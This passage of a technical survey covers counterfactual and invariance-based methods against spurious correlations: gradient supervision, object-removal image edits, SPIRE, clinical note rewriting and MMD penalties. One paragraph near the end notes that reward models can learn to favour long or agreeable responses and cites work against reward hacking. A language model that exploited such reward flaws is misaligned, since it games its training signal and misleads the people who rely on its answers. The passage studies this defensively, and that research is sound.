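A gradient describes a classifier only near the input where it is computed. Suppose the cow classifier used the score s − (b − 1)². At b = 1 its gradient is (1, 0), so the gradient loss is zero for the pair on grass, and the classifier also labels every training photograph correctly. But a cow on sand scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier labels it a camel. Pairs on sand would expose the problem, so the pairs need to cover the kinds of input on which the classifier must work.

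The difference between two versions can also include unintended changes. If erasing an object always leaves a smudge that changes the features half as much as removing the object does, a linear classifier whose weights align with the difference will give the smudge half as much weight as the object. Such traces could account for some of the gain on edited COCO images, since the same network edited the training and test images, but not for the smaller gain on the original, unedited images.

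Joshi and He found that classifiers neglect invariant features that editors leave unchanged. The loss can also worsen this neglect, because it is zero only if no unedited feature has any influence at that point. If 80% of editors contradict a sentence by changing the verb and 20% by changing a number, and each kind of change alters one feature, the loss alone would give a linear classifier weights in the ratio 4 to 1, regardless of how reliable each feature is.

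Good pairs are scarce too. Fan and colleagues note the lack of high-quality edited data for complex tasks. An easy substitute is any example from the other class. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) aligns gradients with the vector from an image to an arbitrary training image of the target class, or to its nearest neighbour in that class. This method is meant to help classifiers resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image, and it would work poorly for removing spurious features. Pairing a cow on grass with a camel on sand gives the difference (2, 2), and aligning gradients with it pushes the classifier toward equal weights on animal and background.

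However, pairs may not have to be minimal edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used looser, machine-written versions of reviews as extra training data and got better results than with minimal edits, although the new texts still had to be fairly similar to the originals. The approximation behind gradient supervision gets worse as the two versions become less similar, so looser pairs may work less well for it than for ordinary training.

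*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) instead uses pairs of examples with the same label, such as one digit in two colours or a portrait before and after an image editor changes the person's gender. The pairs often make up less than 3% of the training data. The loss penalizes differences within a pair in how much each feature contributes to each class score. When the classifier's predictions differ within too many pairs, the method also shrinks the ordinary training step relative to the correction from this loss. Each pair marks only the edited feature as irrelevant, so it does not discourage the classifier from using other invariant features.

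### A retest on pretrained language models

Teney and colleagues left large language models to future work. *PairCFR* later tested the gradient supervision loss on four pretrained models, using the same human-edited texts. Gradient supervision also puts each original and its edit in the same training batch, which could account for part of any gain, so the table includes results for this batching alone. It shows average accuracy on outside data over 10 training runs for reviews and 7 for sentence pairs.

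| Model | Reviews, shuffled | Reviews, same batch | Reviews, gradient loss | Sentence pairs, shuffled | Sentence pairs, same batch | Sentence pairs, gradient loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.3% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 52.7% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| RoBERTa | 87.7% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 63.8% | 66.0% | 65.1% |
| SBERT | 85.1% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 51.7% |
| T5 | 88.1% | 88.7% | 86.2% | 63.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

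(The paper prints 62.8% for T5 on sentence pairs in the same batch, but the five scores behind that figure average 63.2%.)

Gradient supervision raised five of the eight averages and lowered three compared with shuffled data. On sentence pairs, it gave no consistent gain over same-batch training, and on reviews it did worse with SBERT and T5. The gains in the original experiments may therefore depend on the small models used there.

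*PairCFR* proposes a competing contrastive loss that beat gradient supervision on all eight averages, though its researchers had less reason to tune gradient supervision. The contrastive loss separates each text from every text in the batch with a different label, not only from its own edited version. Those other texts differ in many ways, which encourages the model to keep using features that the editors left unchanged.

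## Image edits guided by marked objects

A crowd worker can rewrite a film review in five minutes, but few people can alter a photograph by hand. In two methods from 2021, people only marked where the objects were, and software made the edits. Both methods predate current image generators, and many of their edits were crude, such as a grey box over a person or a tennis racket pasted into a street.

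### Two edits from one box

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, start with an image x and a mark r, which is 1 for pixels inside the object's bounding box or outline and 0 elsewhere. With x̂ as the filling, the mark gives two edited images:

x_removed = (1 − r) ⊙ x + r ⊙ x̂ and x_replaced = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x̂,

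where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a cow in a pasture, x_removed is a pasture without a cow (a label-changing edit) and x_replaced is the same cow on a different background (a label-keeping edit). Nobody has to say what in the background is spurious, because the method treats everything outside the mark as irrelevant.

An empty pasture is not a cow, but it isn't a camel either, so x_removed has no correct label among the classes. Chang and colleagues therefore train the classifier only to avoid the old label y:

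L = −log P(y | x) − log(1 − P(y | x_removed)) − log P(y | x_replaced).

If the classifier gives the empty pasture a 0.9 probability of "cow", the middle term is 2.3. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the term is 0.1. The researchers also tried training the classifier to give every class the same probability when the object is missing, but that did little to remove the spurious correlation.

With only two classes, the middle term encourages the other label as well as discouraging the old one. On Waterbirds, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", so an image of empty water becomes a training example for "landbird". A classifier that ignored the background would give both classes a probability of ½ on such images and have a loss of 0.69. It can lower this loss by counting water as evidence against a waterbird, which reverses the original correlation.

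Chang and colleagues tried filling the marked object's region with grey, random noise, the region's own pixels shuffled, tiles copied from the background, or a plausible continuation of the scene made by a generative network (CAGAN). They replaced backgrounds with noise, shuffled pixels, backgrounds from other classes, or a perturbation designed to mislead the classifier.

### Accuracy with swapped backgrounds

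The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds and on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. In the swapped version of ImageNet-9, every object has a background from the next class in the list. Each row uses the filling that worked best on the swapped images, which makes the edits look slightly better than they are.

| Training data | ImageNet-9, original | ImageNet-9, swapped | Waterbirds, matching | Waterbirds, mismatched |
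|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.0% | 47.5% | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| With objects removed | 80.5% | 50.0% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| With backgrounds replaced | 83.5% | 53.3% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| With both edits | 81.2% | 54.2% | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Accuracy on matching Waterbirds images fell from 98.4% to 95.2%, which would be expected under the two-class loss if the classifier had started to treat water as evidence against the waterbird class. The mismatched column combines both rare groups, so worst group accuracy could be lower than the accuracy reported there.

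On ImageNet-9, training with replaced backgrounds raised accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds more than training with removed objects did. But it also raised accuracy on the original images, so part of the gain probably came from recognizing objects better. Chang and colleagues measured reliance on the background more directly by checking how much swapping an image's background raised the predicted probability of the class that the new background came from. The increase was 10.1 percentage points after training without edits, 9.2 with replaced backgrounds and 7.4 with removed objects.

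Both test sets are composites, made by cutting out objects and pasting them elsewhere. The camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues are a more realistic test, and the gains on them were small. On locations absent from training, the classifier's AUC, a ranking measure where chance is 50%, was 70.2% without edits and 72.3% with both kinds of edit. Standard deviations across three runs were one to two points. Penalizing the classifier's gradient outside the box, which requires the same marks, scored 72.2%, and combining this penalty with object removal scored 74.0%.

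### Finding a spurious object by removing it

A bounding box shows where the object is, but not which part of the surroundings the classifier relies on. SPIRE, the method Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) present in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, first identifies that part. It uses photographs from COCO in which annotators have outlined every object. To test whether a tennis-racket detector depends on people, they cover the person with a grey box in photographs that show both a person and a racket, leaving the racket visible, and count how often the prediction changes. It changed 63% of the time. The detector was right on 86.6% of racket photographs with people and 41.2% of those without.

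They ran this test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 where removing the second object changed the prediction at least 40% of the time. The grey box could have confused the classifier, but for the median pair the prediction changed only 7.7% of the time, so the box is unlikely to explain the 29. A person must still decide whether each dependence is spurious.

Counting how often objects occur together would have missed some of these pairs. The toothbrush detector relied on people, even though people appear in 54% of all the photographs and in 54% of those with a toothbrush. Counting can also flag pairs that do little harm. When Plumb and colleagues built training sets in which two objects nearly always appeared together, 5 of 13 pairs caused little or no loss of accuracy on balanced data.

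### Mixing in edited images

Suppose a training set has 200 photographs, of which 100 contain a person, 100 contain a racket, and 90 contain both. To remove a classifier's dependence on the person when detecting rackets, SPIRE adds edited images until the presence of a person no longer predicts the presence of a racket.

| Contents | Original | New, by removing an object | New, by adding an object | SPIRE total | Random removal total |
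|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 110 |

SPIRE makes each kind of edit with probability (2p − 1)/(2p), where p is the share of images with a person that also have a racket. Here p is 0.9, so the probability is 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, or 40 of every 90 images. After the edits, half the images with a person and half of those without one have a racket.

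The last column shows an earlier method that removes one of the two objects at random from every image. Rackets then appear in 62% of images with a person (90 of 145) and 33% of images without one (55 of 165), so the presence of a person still predicts a racket.

SPIRE also balances the traces of editing between images with and without rackets. Half of the 80 images with a grey box contain a racket, as do half of the 80 with a pasted object. If Plumb and colleagues had only removed people from racket photographs, every grey box would have indicated a racket.

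Most objects are rare, which changes the arithmetic. Take 1,000 photographs: 90 with racket and person, 10 with a racket only, 410 with a person only and 490 with neither. SPIRE adds δ images with the person removed and δ with the racket removed, and chooses δ so that rackets are equally common with and without people:

90/(500 + δ) = (10 + δ)/(500 + δ).

The solution is δ = 80, and both shares become 15.5%. But half of the edited images contain a racket, compared with 10% of the originals, so a grey box is now evidence for a racket. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that matching the overall share would prevent this. They chose one half because a classifier that relied on the box would then make the most mistakes.

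### Results on COCO

Plumb and colleagues corrected all 29 dependences at once by retraining only the final layer. On test photographs weighted to remove the correlation, mean average precision rose from 46.2% to 47.3%. With the original weighting, it fell from 64.1% to 63.7%. It rose from 38.9% to 41.3% on UnRel, a collection of objects in unusual settings. On SpatialSense, a similar collection, the rise from 20.3% to 20.7% was within the variation between runs.

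The largest gain came on a different task, telling runways from streets. Removing the airplanes from runway photographs changed the prediction 50.7% of the time. Training on images with airplanes added and removed raised average precision on balanced data from 48.9% to 83.2%.

They also tested Teney and colleagues' gradient supervision on small training sets with a controlled correlation. It narrowed the accuracy gap between images with and without the spurious object, but lowered balanced accuracy unless the correlation was very strong. SPIRE raised balanced accuracy for strong correlations, both positive and negative.

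### Moving the feature vector instead

Outlining every object is expensive. A variant called SPIRE-R needs only a yes-or-no label for whether each photograph contains a person, and it edits the representation instead of the pixels. Plumb and colleagues first train a linear detector for people on the feature vectors r that enter the final layer. The detector gives the probability

P(person | r) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·r + b)).

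They remove a person by repeatedly subtracting 0.1w from r until this probability is below 0.0001, and add one by repeatedly adding 0.1w until it is above 0.9999. The photograph keeps its racket label in both cases.

They compared the two versions on the racket problem. The recall gap is the difference in accuracy between racket photographs with and without people. The hallucination gap is the same difference for photographs without a racket.

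| Training | Average precision, original data | Average precision, balanced data | Change in recall gap | Change in hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 93.9% | 79.9% | | |
| Pixel edits | 92.9% | 80.5% | −31.3% | −27.3% |
| Representation edits | 94.0% | 81.0% | −9.1% | −44.9% |

The gains on balanced data are smaller than their standard deviations over eight runs (1.3 and 1.7 points), so neither version is clearly better. Editing the representation did less to fix the original problem of the classifier missing rackets that nobody is holding.

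One possible reason is that the detector's direction mixes people with rackets. In COCO, 99% of racket photographs contain a person, so racket features help to predict people, and Kumar and colleagues proved that a linear probe can put weight on such correlates. Suppose the features are (person, racket), the photograph is at (1, 1), and the detector has weights w = (2, 1) and bias b = −1. Each step subtracts (0.2, 0.1), so after the 23 steps it takes to reach the detector's threshold, the vector is at (−3.6, −1.3). The edit has erased the racket features along with the person features, but the photograph is still labeled "racket".

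The procedure also guarantees only that this one detector's output will change. Plumb and colleagues point out that other traces of the person can remain in the vector. Later systems edit entries in a learned dictionary of features instead of following a single direction.

### When the filling becomes a spurious feature

A classifier can sometimes still recognize an object after its region has been filled in. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, a 2019 paper, reports that a pretrained classifier still recognized 13.3% of birds after they were covered in grey, and 8.9% after a generative network filled the gap. Filling an exact outline leaves a bird-shaped patch, so Chang and colleagues used rectangular boxes to remove ImageNet-9 objects.

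A classifier can also satisfy the loss on x_removed by learning that pasture means "cow" unless the image contains a visible patch of noise. It then relies on pasture as much as ever in ordinary photographs. This may be why replacing Waterbirds objects lowered mismatched accuracy from 76.1% to 73.2% with noise and 71.7% with shuffled pixels, while the more natural filling raised it to 85.6%.

SPIRE's balancing reduces this risk when two objects usually appear together, but fails when they rarely do and half the training images contain the target, the object to be detected. In that case SPIRE pastes objects to create images with both and covers objects to create images with neither, so a pasted object always means the target is present and a grey box always means it is absent. SPIRE avoids this problem for rarer targets, such as ties, which seldom appear with cats in COCO, by pasting cats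 into equal numbers of images with and without a tie.

Even in the balanced table of 360 images, editing traces and the presence of a person together help predict whether there is a racket. The 160 edited images contain either a person or a racket, but never both or neither. In 90% of the 200 originals, the two are either both present or both absent. A classifier that recognizes edited images could therefore label 94% of all the images correctly without detecting rackets, by predicting a racket in originals with a person and in edited images without one. A linear final layer cannot easily represent this reversal, which may have helped SPIRE. In a tuning experiment, retraining only that layer gave 70.4% with grey boxes and 70.2% with generated fillings, while retraining the whole network gave 69.4% and 68.2%, respectively.

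Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that no amount of added synthetic data avoids this problem if a classifier can tell real images from synthetic ones, because the real images remain just as skewed. They instead train first on balanced synthetic images and then on real ones, so that the two are never mixed. On a dataset of dogs and birds, worst-group accuracy averaged 30.6% with real images alone, 59.5% when synthetic images balanced the groups in a single mixture, and 72.6% with separate stages.

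### What image generators changed

People no longer need to mark objects by hand. Current systems for removing an object typically locate it from a text prompt, outline it and fill the gap (*Instruction-based Image Editing*, 2026). Some researchers still use the older method, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) adopts both of Chang and colleagues' edits. Others generate edits from the classifier's decisions and have a teacher check them, as in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

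*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) automated background replacement for all of ImageNet. It erases the original object from each new background, since otherwise a pasted cow may stand beside a dog. In one comparison, skipping this step lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 43.0%. The full method, which also mixes in unedited photographs, raised a small vision transformer's accuracy from 79.1% to 81.4% on ordinary test images and reduced the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds.

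Generators can also replace the object while keeping the scene, so that the edited image belongs to a different class. In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) turned landbirds into waterbirds and the reverse, and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.6% to 93.0%. Their automatic filter discarded 924 of 2,412 edits. The result is hardly better than the 92.9% they list for refitting the final layer on balanced data, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues that takes much less compute.

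Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, identify spurious features automatically, so nobody has to mark objects or name the feature in advance. A vision-language model lists keywords for each image, a statistical test picks the keyword most strongly associated with each class, and an editing model follows instructions to change either that feature or the class. They trained a network from scratch on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its matching background, then averaged its accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

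| Added to the originals | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| Label-keeping edits | 66.9% |
| Label-changing edits | 72.0% |
| Both kinds of edit | 74.9% |
| New images generated from captions | 62.0% |

When the last edited set was randomly cut to the size of the original data, the classifier still reached 74.1%, so extra data explains little of the gain. But accuracy on mismatched backgrounds was only 58.3% even with both kinds of edit.

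Even with better filling, erasing a skier from a COCO scene may leave the skis floating, because objects depend on each other. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, instead redraw the whole scene with a model tuned to the original photograph, so the skis can lie on the snow. On photographs of 20 kinds of object without their usual companion, average precision was 24.1% with no added images, 25.3% with ordinary filling and 27.2% with the same number of redrawn scenes. With about five times as many redrawn scenes it reached 29.5%, still far below the 66.4% on photographs where the companion was present. The redrawn scenes also introduced new correlations, such as between wine glasses and dining tables.

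## Clinical notes: rewriting a known confounder

Hospitals record who wrote each clinical note, so researchers who suspect that a classifier relies on writing style don't need to label that spurious feature by hand. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) use these records to train classifiers that predict a patient's condition from notes. They estimate how other caregivers would have written each note, then train on these versions with the original label. The human edits in counterfactually augmented data (CAD), by contrast, flip the label.

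In *Using large language models to accurately analyze doctors' notes*, Patterson (2024) gives templates as an example of style. A template's headings and tables have no inherent link to a patient's illness, but doctors who treat the same kind of patient often use the same template, so a classifier can learn to associate it with the illness. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation* (2025) notes that clinical language models often perform poorly on text from other institutions and in other documentation styles.

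### Why the link breaks at another hospital

The causal graph has four variables: the diagnosis Y, the medical information X\* that bears on it, the caregiver C and the finished note X. The diagnosis determines the medical information, which combines with the caregiver's style to produce the note: Y → X\* → X ← C. Y and C are also correlated, because hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers. The joint probability is

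P(Y) P(X\* | Y) P(C | Y) P(X | X\*, C).

Feder and colleagues assume that only P(C | Y), the assignment of patients to caregivers, changes between environments.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 with heart failure. Caregiver A writes the notes for 90 of the pneumonia patients and 10 of the heart failure patients, and caregiver B writes the rest. A classifier that predicts pneumonia whenever it detects A's style, and heart failure otherwise, is right for 90% of patients. If another hospital assigns patients the opposite way, the same classifier is right for 10%. A classifier that uses only X\* is equally accurate at both hospitals.

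The researchers prove that the best classifier for data in which caregiver and diagnosis are independent also has the best worst-case accuracy over all possible assignments. The proof assumes that X\* can always be read exactly from the note, and that the frequency of each diagnosis and the set of caregivers stay fixed. The theorem therefore covers only the same caregivers seeing different patients, not the harder case of a hospital with new caregivers.

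### Estimating another caregiver's note

Yoav Wald, one of the researchers, described the question to Patterson as "How would this note look had Dr. Beth written it?" A model that copies Dr. Beth's own notes can get this wrong. If most of Dr. Beth's patients have high blood pressure, the notes will always include a reading, and the model may invent one for another doctor's patient.

The rewriting relies on auxiliary data M, such as medications, lab results and vital signs, to match similar patients. It assumes that among patients with the same M, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what any given caregiver would have written. This fails if the choice depends on something missing from M, such as how ill a patient looked on arrival. Each caregiver must also have seen some patients of every kind.

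For the clinical experiments, Feder and colleagues adapt difference-in-differences, a method for estimating effects from before-and-after comparisons. They use a progress note from during the stay and the discharge summary from its end. To estimate patient i's discharge summary in the style of caregiver c, they find a similar patient j who had the same first caregiver but whose discharge summary c wrote. The estimate is

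x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre),

where each x is a vector that a language model computes from a note. The classifiers in the main clinical experiments therefore train on edited vectors, not on readable notes.

For example, let the first number in a vector measure how much breathlessness the note describes and the second how terse it is. Patient j's notes go from (2, 1) to (1, 4), a change of (−1, +3). Adding this change to patient i's progress note, (3, 1), gives an estimated discharge summary of (2, 4). The change reflects both the new caregiver's terser style and patient j's partial recovery, and the method assumes that patient i would have changed by the same amount. If patient i got worse, the estimate describes the wrong medical state. Matching on the diagnosis as well as the auxiliary data reduces this risk.

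A second method asks a language model to rewrite the original text, given other texts that have the desired style and similar auxiliary data. In a synthetic example in the paper, GPT-4 shortens a discharge summary for a man with pneumonia. The new version still mentions the pneumonia and the antibiotics but omits his history of hypertension. This omission is harmless for a pneumonia classifier, but a hypertension classifier would receive a positive example that never mentions the condition.

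With N patients and K caregivers, training minimizes

(1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ),

the average loss of classifier h over every caregiver's version of every note. The original stays in place for the caregiver who wrote it. In the pneumonia example, 200 notes become 400, with 100 for each combination of caregiver and diagnosis, so style no longer predicts the diagnosis.

### How many notes reweighting needs

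A simpler way to break the correlation is to give each original note the weight

wᵢ = P(yᵢ)P(cᵢ)/P(yᵢ, cᵢ).

In the example, each note from a common combination gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56, and each note from a rare one gets 0.25/0.05 = 5. Every combination then has a total weight of 50, but each rare combination has only ten notes, so the peculiarities of those notes have a large influence.

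Feder and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error in balanced data. With probability at least 1 − δ, that error exceeds the training error by no more than

- √(2d·log(1/δ)/N) + w_max·log(1/δ)/N for reweighting,
- √(log(1/δ)/N) + D for counterfactual notes.

Here d is the average squared weight, w_max is the largest weight, and D covers the errors due to imperfect rewriting. If the rewriting is perfect, D is zero and reweighting needs roughly d times as many notes. In the example d = 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.8. If the split were 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, d would be about 25. (The paper's formula for d has the two distributions swapped. That version could never exceed 2 for two diagnoses, but the variance of a reweighted average depends on the squared weights.)

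The paper gives no rate at which this advantage grows with the number of caregivers, and more caregivers need not increase d. If every caregiver has a 9-to-1 skew, with half skewed toward each diagnosis, d is 2.8 whether there are 2 caregivers or 200. Having more caregivers is a problem because each has fewer notes. If 600 notes come from 100 caregivers, each has about six, and about half the caregivers have no note with their rarer diagnosis. Rewriting can fill those gaps if it has suitable matches for each caregiver, but reweighting cannot, because it only adjusts the weights of existing notes.

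Both bounds apply to a classifier chosen in advance, not one fitted to the same data, so the comparison is only a guide. Feder and colleagues also ran simulations with eight caregivers, in which each faulty edit moved the style only part of the way to its target. With 600 examples and a strong correlation, classifiers trained with edits that went 20% of the way on average still beat the baselines. Such edits leave traces of the original caregiver's style, but probably weaken them enough that the classifier relies on them less.

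More data helps reweighting but does not fix bad edits. With enough examples, reweighting did better than edits that went only 20% of the way. Edits that went 30% of the way reached 84.9% accuracy with 1,999 examples, the best result in that comparison, but a classifier given only the real features reached 93.4%. The simulated edits changed the style too little but left the medical content alone, so they do not cover omissions like the missing hypertension.

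### Results at other hospitals

For the clinical tasks, Feder and colleagues trained PubMedBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical abstracts, on MIMIC-III. This collection has over 2 million notes by about 3,500 caregivers at one Boston hospital. They tested the model on notes from other institutions.

Training on counterfactual versions of notes made classifiers better at finding medical conditions. Compared with ordinary training, it raised precision (the share of reported conditions that were correct) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of actual conditions found) by more than 8. Reweighting and invariant risk minimization (IRM) helped less. Counterfactual training also did best at dividing notes from another hospital into sections without seeing their headers. It did not improve results on either task for notes from the training hospital, where style remains a useful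 clue.

The next table covers two other tasks. The first is detecting private demographic details that remain in a note after names, dates and similar identifiers are removed. It is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. The second is predicting whether a restaurant review is favourable, using training data in which mentions of food correlate with the rating at 0.72.

| Training | Demographic details, same hospital | Demographic details, other hospital | Reviews, original data | Reviews, changed correlation |
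|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 79.3 | 66.9 | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 | 84% | 68% |
| Language-model examples without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 | 80% | 62% |
| Counterfactual versions | 79.7 | 71.9 | 84% | 75% |

The examples made without matching lowered both scores in the new environments, so extra machine-written text does not explain the gains. For demographic details, almost all of the improvement is in precision. The drop in F1 between hospitals shrank from 12.4 points to 7.9, but most of it remains. Hospitals also differ in much besides who writes the notes, including their patients.

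The review result is harder to interpret because Feder and colleagues added 2,537 counterfactual reviews but only 1,000 reviews without matching. In the paper's example prompt, they also asked GPT-4 to rewrite a review so that its ratings, including the one for food, match those of another review, rather than to add or remove mentions of food. The edits may therefore have changed more than intended.

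### Counterfactual invariance

Counterfactual notes teach a classifier by example to ignore the caregiver. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the goal as a condition on the classifier itself. Let Z be an attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

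f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) tested a classifier on chest X-ray reports by adding the phrase "chest examination" to every report. The phrase does not change the correct label, but the classifier's recall fell by 2.2% for reports with a medical finding and rose by 2.1% for those without one.

Checking directly whether a predictor is invariant requires counterfactual texts, so Veitch and colleagues instead derive conditions that every invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. An invariant predictor can use only X⊥, the part of the text that Z does not affect, so the conditions follow from how X⊥ relates to Z. That relationship depends on whether the label causes the features or the reverse.

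**The label causes the features.** A disease shapes the note about it. The medical content X⊥ is correlated with the caregiver Z only because both are correlated with the diagnosis Y. Among patients with the same diagnosis that connection disappears, so

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

meaning that predictions are independent of the caregiver within each diagnosis.

**The features cause the label.** Suppose that the label is a nurse's decision, after reading a note, about whether the patient is urgent. Night doctors use a template and day doctors do not, and night nurses mark more patients as urgent. The time of day is then a common cause of the template and the label. If it does not affect how ill patients are, then severity is independent of the template, and

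f(X) ⊥ Z

holds over all patients together. It need not hold within each label. Let severity run from 1 to 4, with each level equally common at all hours, and let nurses mark levels 3 and 4 as urgent by day but levels 2 to 4 at night. Non-urgent patients then have severity 1 or 2 by day but only 1 at night, so severity is correlated with the template among them.

The condition changes again if the correlation comes from how the data were selected. For example, nurses might apply the same standard at all hours, while an archive discards non-urgent notes that lack a template. Severity is then correlated with the template in the archive as a whole but not within each label, so the within-label condition is the right one. This case also requires that the features affected by Z add no information about the label. It may be impossible to tell which case applies from the data alone, so someone must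 know how the data were produced.

### Enforcing the conditions

The penalty for either condition uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two distributions differ. Let a and a′ be random predictions for texts with Z = 0, and b and b′ random predictions for texts with Z = 1. With a similarity function k that is near 1 for close values and near 0 for distant ones,

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

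This is zero when the two distributions match, for a suitable kernel k, such as a Gaussian. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty. To enforce f(X) ⊥ Z, the penalty compares all predictions for the two values of Z. To enforce f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, it compares them separately for each label and adds the results. Either version needs the value of Z for each training example but no edited texts.

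The pneumonia example shows how the wrong penalty does harm. A perfect classifier predicts pneumonia for 90% of A's patients and 10% of B's. It satisfies the within-diagnosis condition but violates f(X) ⊥ Z, which requires equal rates. Suppose a classifier uses only medical content and predicts pneumonia for a share p of pneumonia patients and a share q of heart-failure patients. Its rates are 0.9p + 0.1q for A and 0.1p + 0.9q for B. These are equal only if p = q, and then its predictions carry no information about the diagnosis. A classifier with equal rates could do better only by treating A's and B's notes differently, which the penalty is meant to prevent, and it would still mislabel at least 40% of patients. Veitch and colleagues also found that the wrong penalty did harm in experiments on Amazon reviews and MNLI.

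### When invariance helps in a new environment

If the label causes the features, the best invariant predictor depends on

P(Y | X⊥) ∝ P(X⊥ | Y) P(Y).

Reassigning patients to other caregivers changes neither factor, so the best invariant predictor at the first hospital is also the best invariant predictor at the second, as long as each diagnosis is equally common at both. If pneumonia is rarer at the second, the predictor will overestimate its probability there.

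In the less favourable triage example, nurses mark a patient of severity 2 as urgent only at night, so a hospital with more night admissions has a higher probability of "urgent" at that severity. Even a predictor that ignores the template perfectly would get this probability wrong. Extending the guarantee to this direction requires further assumptions about how the common cause affects the label.

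Even where the guarantee holds, some other predictor may do better in every environment. Veitch and colleagues prove this with a feature that is present only if both Y and Z equal 1. Suppose a note mentions a heart murmur only if the patient has valve disease and caregiver A wrote the note. A patient whose note mentions a murmur then has valve disease at any hospital. But caregiver B would have left the murmur out, so an invariant predictor must ignore it. Without other evidence, that predictor can only give every patient the same probability of valve disease. A predictor that uses this probability except when a murmur is mentioned, and then predicts valve disease, is never worse. Rewriting A's notes in B's style would also discourage a classifier from using the murmur, since it would delete the mention and keep the label.

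### Independence without invariance

The observable conditions are necessary for invariance, but *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that they are far from sufficient. Suppose that for half the patients, a classifier predicts pneumonia if A wrote the note and no pneumonia if B did, and that it does the reverse for the other half. If both halves are equally common for each combination of caregiver and diagnosis, the classifier predicts pneumonia for 50% of patients in every group. Both penalties are then zero, yet changing the caregiver would reverse every prediction. In general, no set of independence conditions limits how often a non-constant yes-or-no predictor would change its answer. Counterfactual examples have an advantage over penalties here, because two versions of one patient's note would be enough to expose the problem.

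Fawkes and Evans also show that exact invariance is rarely possible. In almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if it uses no variable that Z affects. If a caregiver's style affects every feature of a note, only constant predictions are invariant, except in special cases. Feder and colleagues assume one such case, in which a note always reveals X\* exactly. A classifier that is only approximately invariant may still be useful.

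### Later penalties and reward models

*Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes another penalty for the within-label condition. Under certain requirements, this penalty is zero only when the condition holds, as with MMD. It does not need a separate comparison for each label.

Other researchers have applied these ideas to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training by predicting human preferences. A reward model can learn to favour long responses or ones that agree with the user. Rewriting a 100-word response in 50 words without changing anything else is hard, so *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses MMD instead. The method groups responses by length and penalizes differences in reward between groups, either over all responses or separately for preferred and rejected ones. Penalizing differences over all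 responses could also remove a legitimate preference if longer responses tend to answer more of the question.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses edited responses, but notes that improving a relevant quality can accidentally change a spurious one, such as formatting. It therefore also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which teaches the model not to reward bullet points when the content is irrelevant. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal features inside the reward model, and reports that its rewards depend much less on response length than those of strong baselines.

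## Counterfactual knowledge distillation: generate, check, retrain

Hospital records show who wrote each clinical note, so the researchers who rewrote those notes knew which feature to change. Often, though, nobody knows what a classifier relies on. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in microscope images of rat ovaries, which toxicologists use to test chemicals. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to unrelated cues.) The classifier must distinguish primordial follicles, which have a single ring of granulosa cells around the egg, from growing ones, which have more layers.

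Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced one network's answers did not reveal what the network relied on. The researchers then trained a classifier on cropped images of the follicles and used a generative model to alter each image until the classifier changed its answer. To turn a primordial follicle into a "growing" one, the generative model enlarged it without adding cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, but size does not define them. In a 1,507-image version of the dataset, 776 of the 931 primordial follicles are small and 459 of the 576 growing ones are large, so a rule based only on size would be right 82% of the time.

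Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) turns such edits into training data. The edits show what changes the classifier's prediction, so nobody has to name the spurious feature in advance.

### The loop

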